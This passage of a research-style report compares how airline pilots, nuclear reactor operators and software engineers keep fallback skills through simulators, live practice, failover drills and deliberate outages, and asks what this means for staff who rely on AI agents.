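Ebbatson's 2009 doctoral thesis, *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, supports the explanation based on practice. Haslbeck and colleagues summarise it as finding that hand flying in the few weeks before the test affected performance more than hours accumulated over a career. Ebbatson expected the link to be even stronger among long-haul pilots.

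Gillen's results for American pilots fit this pattern less well. The 12 who flew large widebody aircraft did no worse than the 18 who flew smaller narrowbody ones, even though narrowbody pilots typically make many more landings. But the groups were small, and a check pilot graded each manoeuvre from 1 to 5, a much coarser measure than a recording of the flight path, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

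Gillen's grades suggest that pilots keep the skills they use. The highest grade was 3.2, for take-offs, which pilots normally fly with some reference to the basic instruments. The lowest, below 2.4, was for holding, in which an aircraft circles in a fixed pattern while it waits. Pilots rarely if ever do that from basic instruments alone. Both grades fell short of 4, which met the standard for an airline pilot's licence. Yet every pilot had agreed at least somewhat that he or she could use basic instruments to fly a sequence including a take-off with an engine failure, an instrument approach and a go-around, so an airline cannot rely on its pilots to notice that they need more practice.

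The European results show that four simulator events a year, with the content this airline gave them, did not make up for scarce live flying, but they don't rule out that more or better sessions could. If the month before the 2014 test was typical, the first officers made about 200 landings a year and the captains about 40. Closing that gap in the simulator would require 40 extra landings in each of the captains' four events, which would add more than three hours per event at five minutes a landing.

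Captains may need far fewer than that. An instructor can choose harder approaches, correct the pilot's technique and, outside a recency session, immediately reset the simulator for another attempt. Haslbeck and colleagues recommend additional simulator sessions devoted to manual handling, and suggest letting long-haul pilots fly some short-haul routes. An airline could test whether simulator practice is enough by randomly assigning some long-haul captains to extra handling sessions and others to extra short-haul flights, then giving both groups the same unannounced test.

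The content of simulator training would matter as well as the amount. The FAA warns that pilots know many of the compulsory hand-flown exercises so well that their performance may not reveal their underlying skill. It suggests unexpected tasks, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out with no flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control. Gillen's test partly avoided this problem because the pilots flew the manoeuvres without a briefing.

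### Hand flying on passenger flights

Regulators do not currently treat the simulator as a sufficient substitute for live practice. The FAA says that pilots need to exercise their manual skills regularly in both the aircraft and the simulator. It wants airlines to encourage hand flying on normal flights, sometimes for the whole departure and arrival, and potentially for the entire flight. Pilots should practise with different parts of the automation switched off, including the flight director. The captain should decide when conditions are suitable, based on weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience.

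The FAA advises airlines against setting hand-flying quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. It does want airlines to give relief pilots regular time at the controls, because these pilots can otherwise complete many flights with hardly any hand flying.

EASA's bulletin *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (June 2025) is more cautious. It recommends manual flying in training and, "when feasible", on normal flights. EASA notes that the FAA allows extensive hand flying in normal operations, and says airlines should first carefully assess the conditions under which pilots may practise. EASA also wants airlines to monitor flight data for any loss of precision. Neither document is binding, and EASA judged that the problem did not justify a mandatory safety directive.

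EASA has reason for caution, because practice on a real flight exposes passengers to the pilot's mistakes. In a simulator, a pilot can practise a bad approach to the end without endangering anyone. EASA also believes that automation has contributed greatly to safety. It puts the average rate of fatal accidents at 3.0 per million flights for the first generation of jets and 0.1 for the most recent, although engines, air traffic control and training also improved over that time.

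Airlines' policies on manual flying vary widely. Some in Europe require full automation at all times except take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain height. In a 2019 survey by the International Air Transport Association, only 36% of pilots said their airline's policy supported manual flying without restrictions, according to AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency*. About 92% wanted training to put more emphasis on unexpected changes between automatic and manual flight.

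A newer survey covered the people who run pilot training at 22 or 23 airlines; Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) gives both figures. Sunjoo Advani of the consultancy International Development of Technology presented the results in late 2025 and worked on the presentation with Kathy Abbott of the FAA. Only 17% of the airlines, about four, limited manual-flying training to the simulator. All the European airlines used both simulators and normal flights. Most respondents favoured practice on normal flights, but they disagreed about whether any of it should be compulsory.

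The survey is too small to represent the world's airlines, and training managers may answer more favorably than their pilots would. About 30% admitted knowing little about how well their pilots could fly by hand. Every European airline surveyed claimed to know, but Advani doubted some of those answers, partly because safety departments rather than training departments did the monitoring.

The comments help explain why pilots avoid hand flying even where their airline allows it. Airlines record flight data and flag any flight that strays outside set limits. Pilots worry that a slightly untidy manual approach will show up in the records and make them look bad, so they leave the autopilot on. Less experienced pilots also practise hand flying less than experienced ones, although they have more to learn. Some airlines forbid hand-flying practice altogether. An insurer that judged its claims staff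 by how often they agreed with an AI system would give them a similar reason not to practise deciding for themselves.

Flight monitoring can also miss poor technique. Advani described a separate analysis of one airline outside Europe, where 25% to 30% of pilots began using a significant amount of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. The rudder swings the aircraft's nose from side to side. Using it this way was poor technique, but the landings that followed did not necessarily trigger an alert. Advani also recalled a senior instructor who struggled to fly straight and level after switching off the automation.

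Advani thinks simulators are excellent for teaching basic skills, but that they are too forgiving and do little to build confidence. Real flights add weather, busier radio traffic, tiredness and surprise. These are a trainer's observations, and the survey did not test whether pilots who practise on real flights handle failures better than those who practise only in simulators. His proposals include clearer policies on when pilots may fly by hand, and closer cooperation between safety and training departments so that when a landing is flagged, they work out what the pilot needs to practise. He also announced a fully anonymous survey for 2026, which might draw franker answers.

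## How do nuclear plants train operators for accidents they have never faced?

Nuclear reactor operators may work for decades without facing a serious accident, and some may never have seen even an emergency shutdown outside a simulator. Nearly all their experience of serious faults comes from exercises, whereas a long-haul captain who makes only three landings a month is still landing a real aircraft. This makes nuclear power the strongest test of whether exercises can maintain a fallback skill that live work hardly uses.

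Simulators became compulsory in the United States after an accident that simulator training had not prepared the crew for. In March 1979 a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open, and cooling water escaped from the reactor for more than two hours. A light on the control panel led the operators to think the valve had closed. They also saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling system, and concluded that the system held too much water. They cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted. The presidential commission on the accident found that the operators' training simulator could not reproduce a rising water level while the pressure was falling.

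In 1982 Congress directed the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to set requirements for simulator training. The NRC wrote its 1987 simulator rules to comply with that law, according to *Rulemaking Plan for Changes to 10 CFR Part 55* (Travers, 1999). From then on, part of every operator's licensing test had to take place on a simulator. Every operating plant eventually acquired a simulator modelled on its own control room, according to a 2001 NRC rule in the Federal Register.

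### A copy of one control room

A plant-referenced simulator copies the control room of one plant, including the consoles, and lets operators use that plant's procedures. A computer model calculates how the plant would respond to each action. An instructor at a separate station can choose the starting conditions and introduce faults.

The July 2026 text of eCFR's *Operators' Licenses* (1987) requires the plant's owner to test the simulator throughout its life against the plant's actual or predicted behaviour, and to correct any discrepancies. If licence applicants use the simulator for their required practice in controlling the reactor, its model must also match the plant's most recent load of fuel. At a new plant, the company decides when its simulator is ready and the NRC then inspects it, according to the NRC's *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing*.

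The industry standard behind these checks is the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Use in Operator Training and Examination* (2009). It includes testing the simulator after real plant events, when engineers can compare its behaviour with the plant's records. The society withdrew that edition in 2019, and in April 2026 the NRC announced that it was updating its guide to follow a newer edition, according to PRIA's *NRC Refines Rules for Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* (2026).

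There are no records of an accident that has never happened, so engineers can check a simulator's predictions for the worst faults only against other calculations. Simulators can also differ from the plant as it currently is. Travers warned that a typical one might combine the plant's current characteristics with some that engineers had already replaced and others they had only planned. Even a perfect copy of the control room is less useful for practising an accident that disables the instruments, as happened at Fukushima in 2011.

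### The two-year training programme

US operators must complete back-to-back requalification programmes, each lasting no more than 24 months. Plants typically divide each programme into cycles and repeat the same training in successive weeks for different crews, according to the NRC's inspection procedure *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2025). While one crew trains, the others can keep the reactor running.

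The rules do not set the share of working time that operators must spend in training. Plants commonly have five or six crews. If a plant with six crews trains one crew every week of the year, each crew spends about 17% of its weeks in training, or almost nine weeks a year. With five crews, the share is 20%. Some of that time goes to lectures, but it is still much more training than the four simulator events a year at the European airline that Haslbeck and colleagues studied.

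Operators take an operating test every calendar year and a written examination once in each two-year programme. The operating test samples twelve kinds of ability, including interpreting alarms, running emergency cooling systems and working as part of the control-room team. It can include simulated accidents for the whole crew and separate tasks for individuals. Operators who fail may have to stop working shifts until they retrain and pass another test. If at least half of those taking an examination fail, the NRC may inspect the plant's whole training programme.

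Section 55.59 of the rules lists 27 operations and faults to practise, where they apply to the plant's design:

- Twelve come up every year. They include starting up and shutting down the reactor, making large power changes by hand, and losing coolant, electrical power or feedwater, the water that the plant turns into steam.
- The other fifteen come up every two years. They include control rods that will not move, damaged fuel, a broken main steam pipe, a failed nuclear instrument, and a malfunction in an automatic system that affects the nuclear reaction.

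Operators may use the simulator for any of these that they do not perform at the plant. Senior operators get credit for directing the others. The NRC may instead approve a programme that the plant has designed by analysing what its operators' jobs require. The plant then has to revise the programme based on how trained staff perform at work, as in evidence-based training for pilots.

### Seven shifts a quarter

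Operators must do live work as well as simulator training. To keep a licence active under section 55.53, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter in a position that requires the licence. Time in the simulator does not count towards this, though an airline pilot can satisfy the US recency rule entirely in a simulator.

The minimum of seven 8-hour shifts per quarter is still low. It comes to 56 hours, about 11% of the 520 hours in a quarter of full-time work, so a manager or instructor could spend most of the quarter on other work and remain an active operator.

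An operator who misses the minimum must work 40 hours on shift under a licensed colleague's direction before resuming the job. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and every shift-handover procedure. The plant must also certify that the operator's qualifications are current.

The tour and the handovers bring the returning operator up to date with the state of the plant. On a real shift, operators learn which pumps are out for repair, which instruments have been unreliable and what work the previous crew left unfinished. They also work with real colleagues and make decisions that have consequences. But a calendar quarter of uneventful shifts gives an operator no practice in finding a leak inside the reactor building or coping without electrical power.

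### Earning a licence on the simulator

Licence applicants must make at least five significant changes to the reactor's power or reactivity, which determines whether the chain reaction grows or dies away. The 1987 rules required them to do this at a real plant. Travers reported that some plants struggled to find opportunities. Plants restarting after a long shutdown had to interrupt the return to full power so that applicants could take turns at the controls.

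Since November 2001, applicants have been able to make all five changes on a plant-referenced simulator. The NRC had doubted that simulator experience was equivalent to operating a plant, but thought the technology had improved enough to change the rule. It also noted that practice on a working reactor could be expensive and carried some risk. A simulator could offer larger power changes and a better setting for learning.

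The NRC received 15 comment letters on the proposal, and 12 supported it. Some critics objected to licensing people who had operated only a simulator, and one argued that simulators lacked the stress of a real plant. The NRC replied that applicants would still have to spend substantial time on the job under supervision. It considered routine power changes, whether in a simulator or a plant, to cause little stress compared with a major emergency, real or simulated. Its staff had watched operators for about 15 years and noticed no difference in their demeanour between simulators and real control rooms.

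That is weak evidence about accidents, because the people observed were making ordinary changes to a properly working reactor. People who look equally calm during routine work might still behave differently when a mistake could release radiation.

Another commenter pointed out that some licensed operators had never experienced a real reactor trip, the rapid shutdown that stops the chain reaction, and feared that stress would cause them to make too many errors during their first one. In its reply in the Federal Register, the NRC accepted that such operators might exist, because many plants were achieving record runs with few unplanned trips, and concluded that this made good simulators more important. The American Nuclear Society similarly observed in 2009 that plants now routinely ran from one refuelling to the next without stopping, which gave operators fewer chances to gain experience and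 made the simulator more vital. This is close to Bainbridge's final irony about successful automation.

### Rules for new reactors

The newest US rules rely even less on live work for some reactors. Part 53, an optional system for licensing new plants, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* (2026). Part 53's requirements for operators depend on whether the reactor needs human action to limit the consequences of an accident.

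Operators need individual licences if the reactor relies on human help to limit an accident, and eCFR's *Training, examination, and proficiency program* requires their training to be based on a systematic analysis of their work. If the reactor can limit an accident without human help, operators work under a general licence. eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* still requires them to train, handle the controls of the plant or a simulator, and pass requalification examinations. Anyone who fails or misses an examination must stop working as an operator until they complete any necessary retraining and pass a retake.

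The company proposes how often to hold these examinations, subject to the NRC's approval. It must also run a programme that keeps operators familiar with their duties and the state of the plant. The rules set no minimum number of shifts and explicitly allow the use of simulators to maintain proficiency. The NRC has therefore given companies the most freedom at the plants where a loss of human skill should matter least. An insurer could not justify the same freedom just by showing that its AI agents rarely fail, because the exemption depends on what happens if nobody steps in.

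### How many working operators fail

The best national figures on requalification are old. Taylor (1996), in *Annual Status Report on the Administration of NRC's Requalification Program*, reported that the NRC had examined 4,290 operators between the 1989 and 1994 financial years. About 90% passed. Those who failed were already licensed, in a system that required both live shifts and regular training. The pass rate does not show whether they had forgotten something, had never learned it properly or had performed badly under examination pressure.

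By 1995 the NRC had dropped its requirement that every operator pass an NRC-run examination during each six-year licence, and it no longer tracked how many passed or failed. Plants now normally set and mark these examinations themselves, and NRC inspectors collect the results every year. In the 1995 financial year, the NRC rated all 58 training programmes it inspected as satisfactory, meaning only that its staff had seen no need to hold their own examinations.

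A high pass rate is also less reassuring if operators know what will be on the test. Inspectors had found by 1999 that test items were being used repeatedly within the same training programme, among other weaknesses (NRC, 1999). An operator could then pass partly by remembering the test. The NASA researchers suspected a similar weakness in the 747 pilots' training.

### Familiar accidents and misleading instruments

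Two large simulator studies show how much harder an accident becomes when it differs from the version crews have practised. Liao, Forester, Dang and colleagues (2016) brought the results together in *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance*. They wanted to compare what real crews did with the predictions of human reliability analysis (HRA), which estimates how likely people are to fail at a task.

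In the international study, 14 crews of licensed operators worked through simulated accidents at the Halden research laboratory in Norway. In one, a tube broke inside a steam generator, where heat from the reactor turns water into steam. Radioactive water then leaked into the steam side of the plant, and the crew had to find and isolate the damaged generator. The simpler version resembled an event crews might meet in routine training. In the harder version, a steam pipe broke at the same time, and the crew lost the radiation readings that normally reveal such a leak.

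Another accident cut off the feedwater, the reactor's normal means of cooling. The crew had to pump in emergency water and release it through relief valves, a method called bleed and feed. The procedure required them to start when the water level fell below 12% in two of the three steam generators. In the harder version, two of the gauges stuck slightly above 12% while the generators emptied, so a crew that followed the procedure literally would never have started.

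The US study used a plant's own training simulator and four crews. The crews also faced a broken steam generator tube, once by itself and once after a loss of feedwater that helped to hide it.

| Task | Failures in the clearer version | Failures in the more misleading version |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the broken steam generator (international study) | 1 of 14 crews | 7 of 14 crews |
| Start bleed and feed before the generators run dry (international study) | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
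| Order the closure of a backup valve within five minutes when a relief valve leaks (international study) | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Isolate the broken steam generator (US study) | 0 of 3 | 3 of 4 |

In the relief-valve task, which closely resembles what happened at Three Mile Island, a valve stayed partly open after the crew tried to close it. When the panel correctly showed the valve as open, all seven crews ordered the backup valve closed in time, but when it wrongly showed the valve as closed, none of the other seven crews did. These crews trained and worked long after the accident had made this kind of valve well known.

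A crew that failed a task would not necessarily have lost the reactor. Liao and colleagues set stricter limits than safety analysts would normally use, and crews that missed a limit often completed the task later. All seven crews that started bleed and feed too late still started it within 25 minutes of the steam generators running dry. The harder accidents also combined faults in deliberately unusual ways. In the US study, crews had about 40 minutes to deal with the hidden tube break but two to three hours for the simple one, so the two accidents differed in the time available as well as in the misleading evidence.

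Even with these reservations, the results suggest that practising the standard form of an accident does not reliably prepare a crew for a disguised one. The crews were licensed operators, so ordinary shifts had not prepared them for it either. An exercise can at least reveal the weakness and let the crew work on it. Similarly, a claims office that rehearsed only a complete shutdown of its AI agents would learn little about a failure in which the agents kept producing plausible but wrong summaries.

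Crews handling the same accident also differed widely in their route through the procedures, their speed and how they divided the work. A small difference in their first actions could change the state of the plant and the timing of later clues. Some operators followed instructions literally even when they understood the purpose, and waited for conditions to worsen to the written threshold. Liao and colleagues thought that misunderstanding the situation had more serious consequences than slips such as skipping a step, which crews could often catch quickly.

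Differences like these make the average crew a poor guide to the crew on duty. A record without failures also proves little, because even when no crew failed a task, the data from 10 or 14 crews were compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. Expert judgement did not make up for the limited data, since the analysts tended to underestimate failures on the hardest tasks. In the international study, their estimates for the same task typically differed by a factor of about 10 to 100, even after Liao and colleagues removed the highest and lowest estimates.

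### Do simulator scores predict performance in real events?

Neither study answers this question, because both compared analysts' predictions with crews' performance in a simulator and did not track how the crews performed in real plant events. The NRC based its case for the 2001 rule on better technology and its staff's observations, and did not cite a comparison between crews' simulator scores and how well the same crews handled real faults.

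Serious accidents are too rare to provide many cases, but unplanned shutdowns and equipment failures are more common. A plant could compare each crew's latest simulator scores with that crew's speed and errors in the next such event. Researchers would probably need to combine records from many plants to have enough events, and to adjust for differences in difficulty between them.

NRC inspectors already make some of the necessary observations. At most sites, they watch at least four control-room activities and four training or examination sessions a year. They prefer higher-risk control-room work, such as start-ups, power changes and the response to unplanned events. They also check whether the plant has revised its training after significant operator errors. This check can reveal a gap in the training, but not whether crews that score well in the simulator make fewer errors in the plant.

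The choice of score would affect how good a crew appears. In a study of crews at a plant outside the United States in 1990, Huang found that the time a team took to carry out key actions was generally a poor guide to its quality as rated in interviews. Ratings of the team's performance during exercises agreed reasonably well with the interviews. A crew that acts quickly may have understood the fault or guessed, so researchers would need to record how it reached its decisions as well as how long it took.

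## What do failover drills and deliberate outages test in software operations?

Nuclear operators rehearse serious accidents on simulators rather than on working reactors. Software companies can test the live system by switching off a server that customers are using, watching what happens and switching it back on, so they don't have to rely on a simulator that may be inaccurate. But many of these tests check whether the software recovers without help, and when it does, staff get no practice in taking over.

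### Restoring from backup

In a restore test, staff load a stored copy of the company's data onto a separate machine and start the software. They check that the records are complete and note how long the work took. The age of the newest record shows how much data the company would lose in a real disaster. The exercise mainly tests the machinery, but it also tests the written procedure if the person doing it has never done it before and follows the instructions exactly.

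A company that never tries restoring its backups may not know that they don't work. In January 2017, an engineer at the software company GitLab accidentally deleted its main database. GitLab reported that its scheduled backups had been failing because of mismatched software versions, and that mail filters had rejected the warnings. The company recovered using a copy that an engineer happened to have made about six hours earlier.

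### Switching to a standby site

Failover moves a service from a failed system to a standby one. In a drill, engineers check that the standby site has up-to-date data and enough capacity, redirect users to it, watch whether the service still works, and later move them back. The drill tests only the machinery if software does the switching, but it also tests the procedure and the people if engineers have to follow instructions and make decisions.

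According to *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017), Netflix ran failover drills about once a month. The software behind its menus, search and recommendations ran in three regions of Amazon's cloud. Netflix could not switch off an Amazon region, so its engineers acted as if one had failed and sent that region's users to the other two, in exercises called Chaos Kong. They predicted that the number of people starting a video each second would hardly change.

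A failover drill that deliberately takes a region out of service checks that the remaining regions can take the load. In a real failure, engineers would also have to recognise from confusing signals that a region was in trouble and decide to abandon it. A drill that starts with that decision already made gives them no practice at either.

### Injecting faults into a running service

Netflix's Chaos Monkey randomly shuts down the virtual machines that run the company's services, but only in working hours, when engineers can respond quickly. Netflix built it to push engineers to design services that survive the loss of a machine, and Basiri and colleagues report that all of them came to do this routinely. As the designs improved, shutdowns less often gave engineers a problem to solve.

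A later Netflix system runs more careful experiments. Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019), in *Automating chaos experiments in production*, explain it with the bookmarks service, which remembers where a viewer stopped watching. If bookmarks fail, people should still be able to watch, though they may have to find their place again. The steps below follow that example, with invented numbers of viewers and failures:

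1. Define normal behaviour. Engineers choose a measure of whether customers are getting what they came for, such as successful video starts. Suppose 99.5% of attempts normally succeed.
2. Predict the effect. The engineers expect the rate to stay at 99.5% without bookmarks.
3. Limit who can be harmed. The system randomly picks 1% of users for the experiment and another 1% for comparison. With a million people watching, each group has 10,000. The service that calls bookmarks runs on 180 servers, so each group gets its own two.
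4. Inject the fault. Every request for a bookmark from the experimental group now returns an error.
5. Compare the groups. If everyone tries to start one video, about 50 attempts should fail in the comparison group. If 60 fail in the experimental group, chance could easily explain the difference. If 1,000 fail, viewers depend on bookmarks more than the engineers thought.
6. Stop. The system ends the experiment early if it is hurting too many customers. Suppose the limit is 100 more failures than in the comparison group. At the higher failure rate, the experiment would reach that limit after about 1,050 attempts in each group.

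In the bad case, the experiment stops about 100 people from watching, or slightly more because the data arrive a few seconds late. Without the early stop, it would affect 950 people, and a real failure across all million viewers would affect 95,000. Netflix also ran these experiments only from 9 to 5 on weekdays, kept them below 5% of traffic in any region, and allowed none during a failover.

The experiments found services whose timeouts were too long or too short, and services that were more critical than their owners had intended. They could also give false confidence. In one, Netflix coped well when a service returned errors, but the experiment had not covered the kind of failure that occurred in a later incident, when that service's servers were missing from the company's internal directory. A sample of all viewers can also hide a fault that affects only one brand of television.

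Basiri and colleagues at Netflix initially expected engineers to design experiments on their own services, which would have made them think about how those services might fail. Only a few teams did so regularly. The central team then wrote software to choose and run experiments automatically, and checked any apparent weaknesses itself. Netflix could then find more faults, but the engineers who would have to deal with them were less involved in finding them.

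The same design could test people. A claims office could withhold the AI's summary from a random 1% of claims and compare handlers' speed and accuracy on those claims with their results on another 1% where they have the summary. This would measure how well handlers work without the summary and give them a little practice. Because the claims are real, the office would need a second check before paying or refusing them.

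### Role-playing an incident

On-call engineers take turns responding to alarms. In a role-play, a facilitator who knows the cause of an invented failure gives one of them the first alarm. The engineer says what he or she would check, the facilitator describes the result, and they continue until the engineer has found the cause and chosen a remedy. Others may play worried managers or customers.

Role-play tests people, and also the written procedure if they use it. It cannot test the systems themselves, because the result of an action such as a restart depends on what the facilitator believes would happen. Google's disaster programme began with role-play exercises in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*.

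Newer drills include working tools. *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* (Kalache, 2026) describes a simulated failure of an online shop. An engineer investigates with monitoring tools and directs the response while AI-generated colleagues, including a chief executive, send messages. Kalache finds the simulation realistic, but his employer, Rootly, developed it with a company that sells such simulations.

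### Google's yearly disaster tests

Google's Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT) grew from role-play into a yearly event in which the company breaks its own live systems. *Weathering the Unexpected* (Krishnan, 2012) reports that hundreds of staff take part over several days. The organisers bar experts, leaders and other key people from helping, to see whether everyone else can manage.

The event has rules to limit the damage:

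- A technical team drawn from several departments reviews every test, and every test needs a plan for reversing it.
- Staff can try a new test in an isolated environment first, although this may differ from the real system.
- A team that already knows its service would fail can say so and skip the outage. No team can skip it by saying that its service would pass.
- A command centre follows all the tests and steps in when one goes wrong.
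- Managers concentrate on fixing the fault and do not reprimand the people involved.

By 2020, Google was also using spare capacity for testing and stopping a test before it needed that capacity again (Treynor, 2020, *Building resilient systems to weather the unexpected*).

DiRT started with safe tests of individual services, some of them not very useful. The first major outage took down the servers that manage Google's source code, and showed that several critical functions had no second copy. The organisers then simulated an earthquake near the headquarters in Mountain View, California, by shutting down a data centre and disconnecting the headquarters from the network.

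Some teams had planned to move their services from the data centre to their office workstations, but the outage had cut those off too. It also broke the login system and locked most teams out of their computers. Unable to work, they all went to dinner at once and overwhelmed the cafés.

Other failures involved procedures and people. Offices elsewhere had to take over on-call duty, but redirecting alerts to them required a system that was down. The software for approving internal business decisions moved to another site, but the critical approvers were all in Mountain View, and only they could change who was allowed to approve.

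In Google's first DiRT exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people tried to join, which revealed that the line held only 40. In another test, staff had to run a data centre on generators for a long period and buy large amounts of diesel without the usual approvers. Google had an emergency spending procedure, but the staff did not know where to find it, and one employee offered to put the six-figure bill on his own credit card.

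As these examples show, an outage exercise can reveal faults that nobody has thought of, which a simulator cannot include. The organisers choose only the first failure, and the consequences depend on how the real organisation works, so one exercise revealed that the approvers were unreachable without anyone having to predict it.

A live test can still fail to test what it was meant to. In *Google Vs. Zombies* (Claburn, 2013), Krishnan recalls a simulated network fault that nobody noticed because the team had run it when there was almost no traffic. To test for slower and subtler failures, her team sometimes has corrupt data put into a system to see how long staff take to find the problem. This resembles an AI system producing plausible but wrong claim summaries more closely than a complete shutdown does.

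A yearly event gives any one engineer little repeated practice. Krishnan recommends testing routine failovers and on-call handovers continuously, and keeping the yearly event for complicated failures that involve several teams. Small faults can block a large recovery. For instance, if a data centre is lost, engineers may not be able to move anything else until they have moved the service that looks up network addresses.

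### What the evidence consists of

The accounts of DiRT and Chaos Monkey come from people who worked on them. These accounts are good evidence that exercises find faults, since the faults they describe are specific and sometimes embarrassing. However, they do not compare each company's outages with what would have happened without the exercises.

Wider reviews do not fill this gap. *Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2024) reviews 96 academic and practitioner sources on fault injection from 2016 to April 2024. The academic papers mostly proposed new tools or techniques, often without fully testing them in practice, while practitioners increasingly reported their own experience. The review lists twelve ways to judge an experiment, most of which measure the system, such as its response time or error rate. One is feedback from engineers on how well they responded, which does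 not test their skill.

*Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 practitioner sources, 32 of them from vendors' websites. The review covered which ideas practitioners consider important, so it cannot show whether fault injection shortens outages. Even if companies that run these exercises clearly had shorter outages, the exercises might not be the reason, because those companies probably also pay for spare servers and better monitoring.

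### Tests that financial rules require

Financial regulators require some of these tests. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and many other financial firms to test their recovery plans for computer systems at least once a year. All but the smallest firms must include a switch from their main systems to backup ones in these tests. A more detailed EU standard from 2024 requires the tests to check whether staff, as well as systems and suppliers, can respond adequately.

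Firms that regulators select must also undergo a simulated attack on their live systems, normally at least every three years. The staff who defend those systems do not know about it beforehand, so the exercise tests whether they notice an attack and whether they can stop it.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Regulation SCI in 2014 to cover stock exchanges, clearing agencies and other core parts of the securities markets. These organizations must have recovery plans that aim to restore critical systems within two hours of a widespread disruption and resume trading by the next business day. At least once a year, they must test the plans with selected member firms and coordinate the tests across the industry. Joint tests can show whether customers can connect to a company's backup site, which the company could not discover by itself.

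An insurer could pass a switchover test by moving its claims agents to a second data centre. The move protects it against losing the first data centre, but a fault in the agents would move with them. Only a test without the agents would show whether claims staff could do the work.

### AI agents as first responders

On-call engineers get much of their practice from ordinary alarms, which AI agents are now starting to investigate. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm that goes off for an Amazon team at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. In under 14 minutes, an agent diagnoses the problem, rules out the alternatives and recommends what to do next. The engineer reads the agent's findings, decides what to do and types one sentence.

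Meta's automated investigation system has a similar effect. In three test scenarios described in *DrP* (2025), it cut the number of steps by a factor of 4 to 20, and engineers only had to read the results. It also let junior engineers handle complex investigations, but they may learn less about how to investigate even as they complete more investigations.

*A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) contrasts human operators, who build up a mental model of how a system's parts depend on each other and how they have failed before, with current agents, which start each incident without that knowledge. If an agent investigates an incident, both the agent and the human operators could miss out on the lesson unless someone records it.

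D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, tried to preserve such lessons in the runbook, the team's written instructions for handling incidents. Their agent consulted the runbook and posted a first assessment of each problem, typically within 36 seconds. In the second half of the study, it also compared that assessment with what had solved the problem and suggested changes to the runbook, so each incident also tested the written instructions.

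The study covered 232 incident tickets over 17 weeks, with eight on-call engineers at Amazon Web Services. It had no comparison group and did not measure anyone's skill. It also does not clearly show faster work, since tickets from automatic alarms stayed open for an average of about 4.2 days in the first phase and 4.7 in the second, based on the study's weekly figures.

AI agents still leave difficult work for people. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (2026), Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, praises AI's ability to search logs but finds that it still struggles to tell a cause from a coincidence. In the survey behind *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), 40.6% of developers wanted AI to help them understand what was happening during an incident, but respondents did not want it to change live systems without explicit human oversight.

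People disagree about whether engineers need to keep their old skills. Kalache predicts that average repair times will fall but the hardest incidents will take much longer, because the people called in will no longer be familiar with their systems. Great Circle (2026) likewise expects engineers who rarely troubleshoot by hand to get worse at it. InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* (2026) reports similar concerns from an industry discussion and lists simulations and deliberate outages among the proposed remedies. These claims are plausible, given what happens to pilots, but they are opinions, and some come from companies that sell simulations.

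Google engineers Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues take the opposite view in *AI in SRE*, calling it "counterproductive" to preserve manual skills artificially when the work has outgrown them. They want engineers to design safeguards and evaluate agents instead. At the highest of their five levels of autonomy, an agent handles a whole incident by itself, even one that no simple written procedure covers.

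Their case is strong where AI-written code changes a system faster than people can keep up with it. But Google's method of evaluating agents depends on past incidents for which human experts have verified the right answer. People who have stopped handling incidents may become worse at recognising a good diagnosis, so evaluating agents still requires some of the skill used in handling incidents. The agents can also fail. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026), who co-wrote both Netflix papers, considers them the most complex software people have ever built.

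### Rehearsing the loss of AI tools

*What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* (Slater-Robins, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had overlapping outages lasting two to three hours in early September 2026. A team that had planned to switch from one provider to another could have found both unavailable. In announcing its webinar *How do you respond when your AI tooling and models fail?*, incident.io claimed that most engineering teams had not treated AI tools as dependencies and that nobody had written runbooks for incidents caused by their failure. The company gave no figures, and it sells incident management products.

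A team could easily arrange a rehearsal by blocking its agents for an afternoon, injecting a harmless fault, and seeing whether the on-call engineer can find it with ordinary tools. This would also show whether the runbook still makes sense to a person after months of being read mainly by agents.

A second exercise could leave the agent running but have it give a wrong diagnosis. In *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'* (Salter, 2026), Beth Adele Long of Adaptive Capacity Labs warns that bad AI predictions harm people's performance much more than good ones improve it.

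## How realistic must an exercise be for its lessons to carry over?

A software team that blocks its own AI agents for an afternoon practises on the real system. Pilots and nuclear operators mostly practise on simulators, whose builders must decide which parts of the real task to reproduce closely. There are several kinds of fidelity, and an exercise can be high in one and low in another.

Physical fidelity is how closely the equipment looks, feels and moves like the real thing. Fidelity of information means people get the same evidence as in the real task, at the same moments and with the same gaps and errors. Fidelity of decisions means they must make the same decisions, including whether anything is wrong. Fidelity of pressure comes from deadlines, interruptions, surprise and the knowledge that a mistake could hurt someone.

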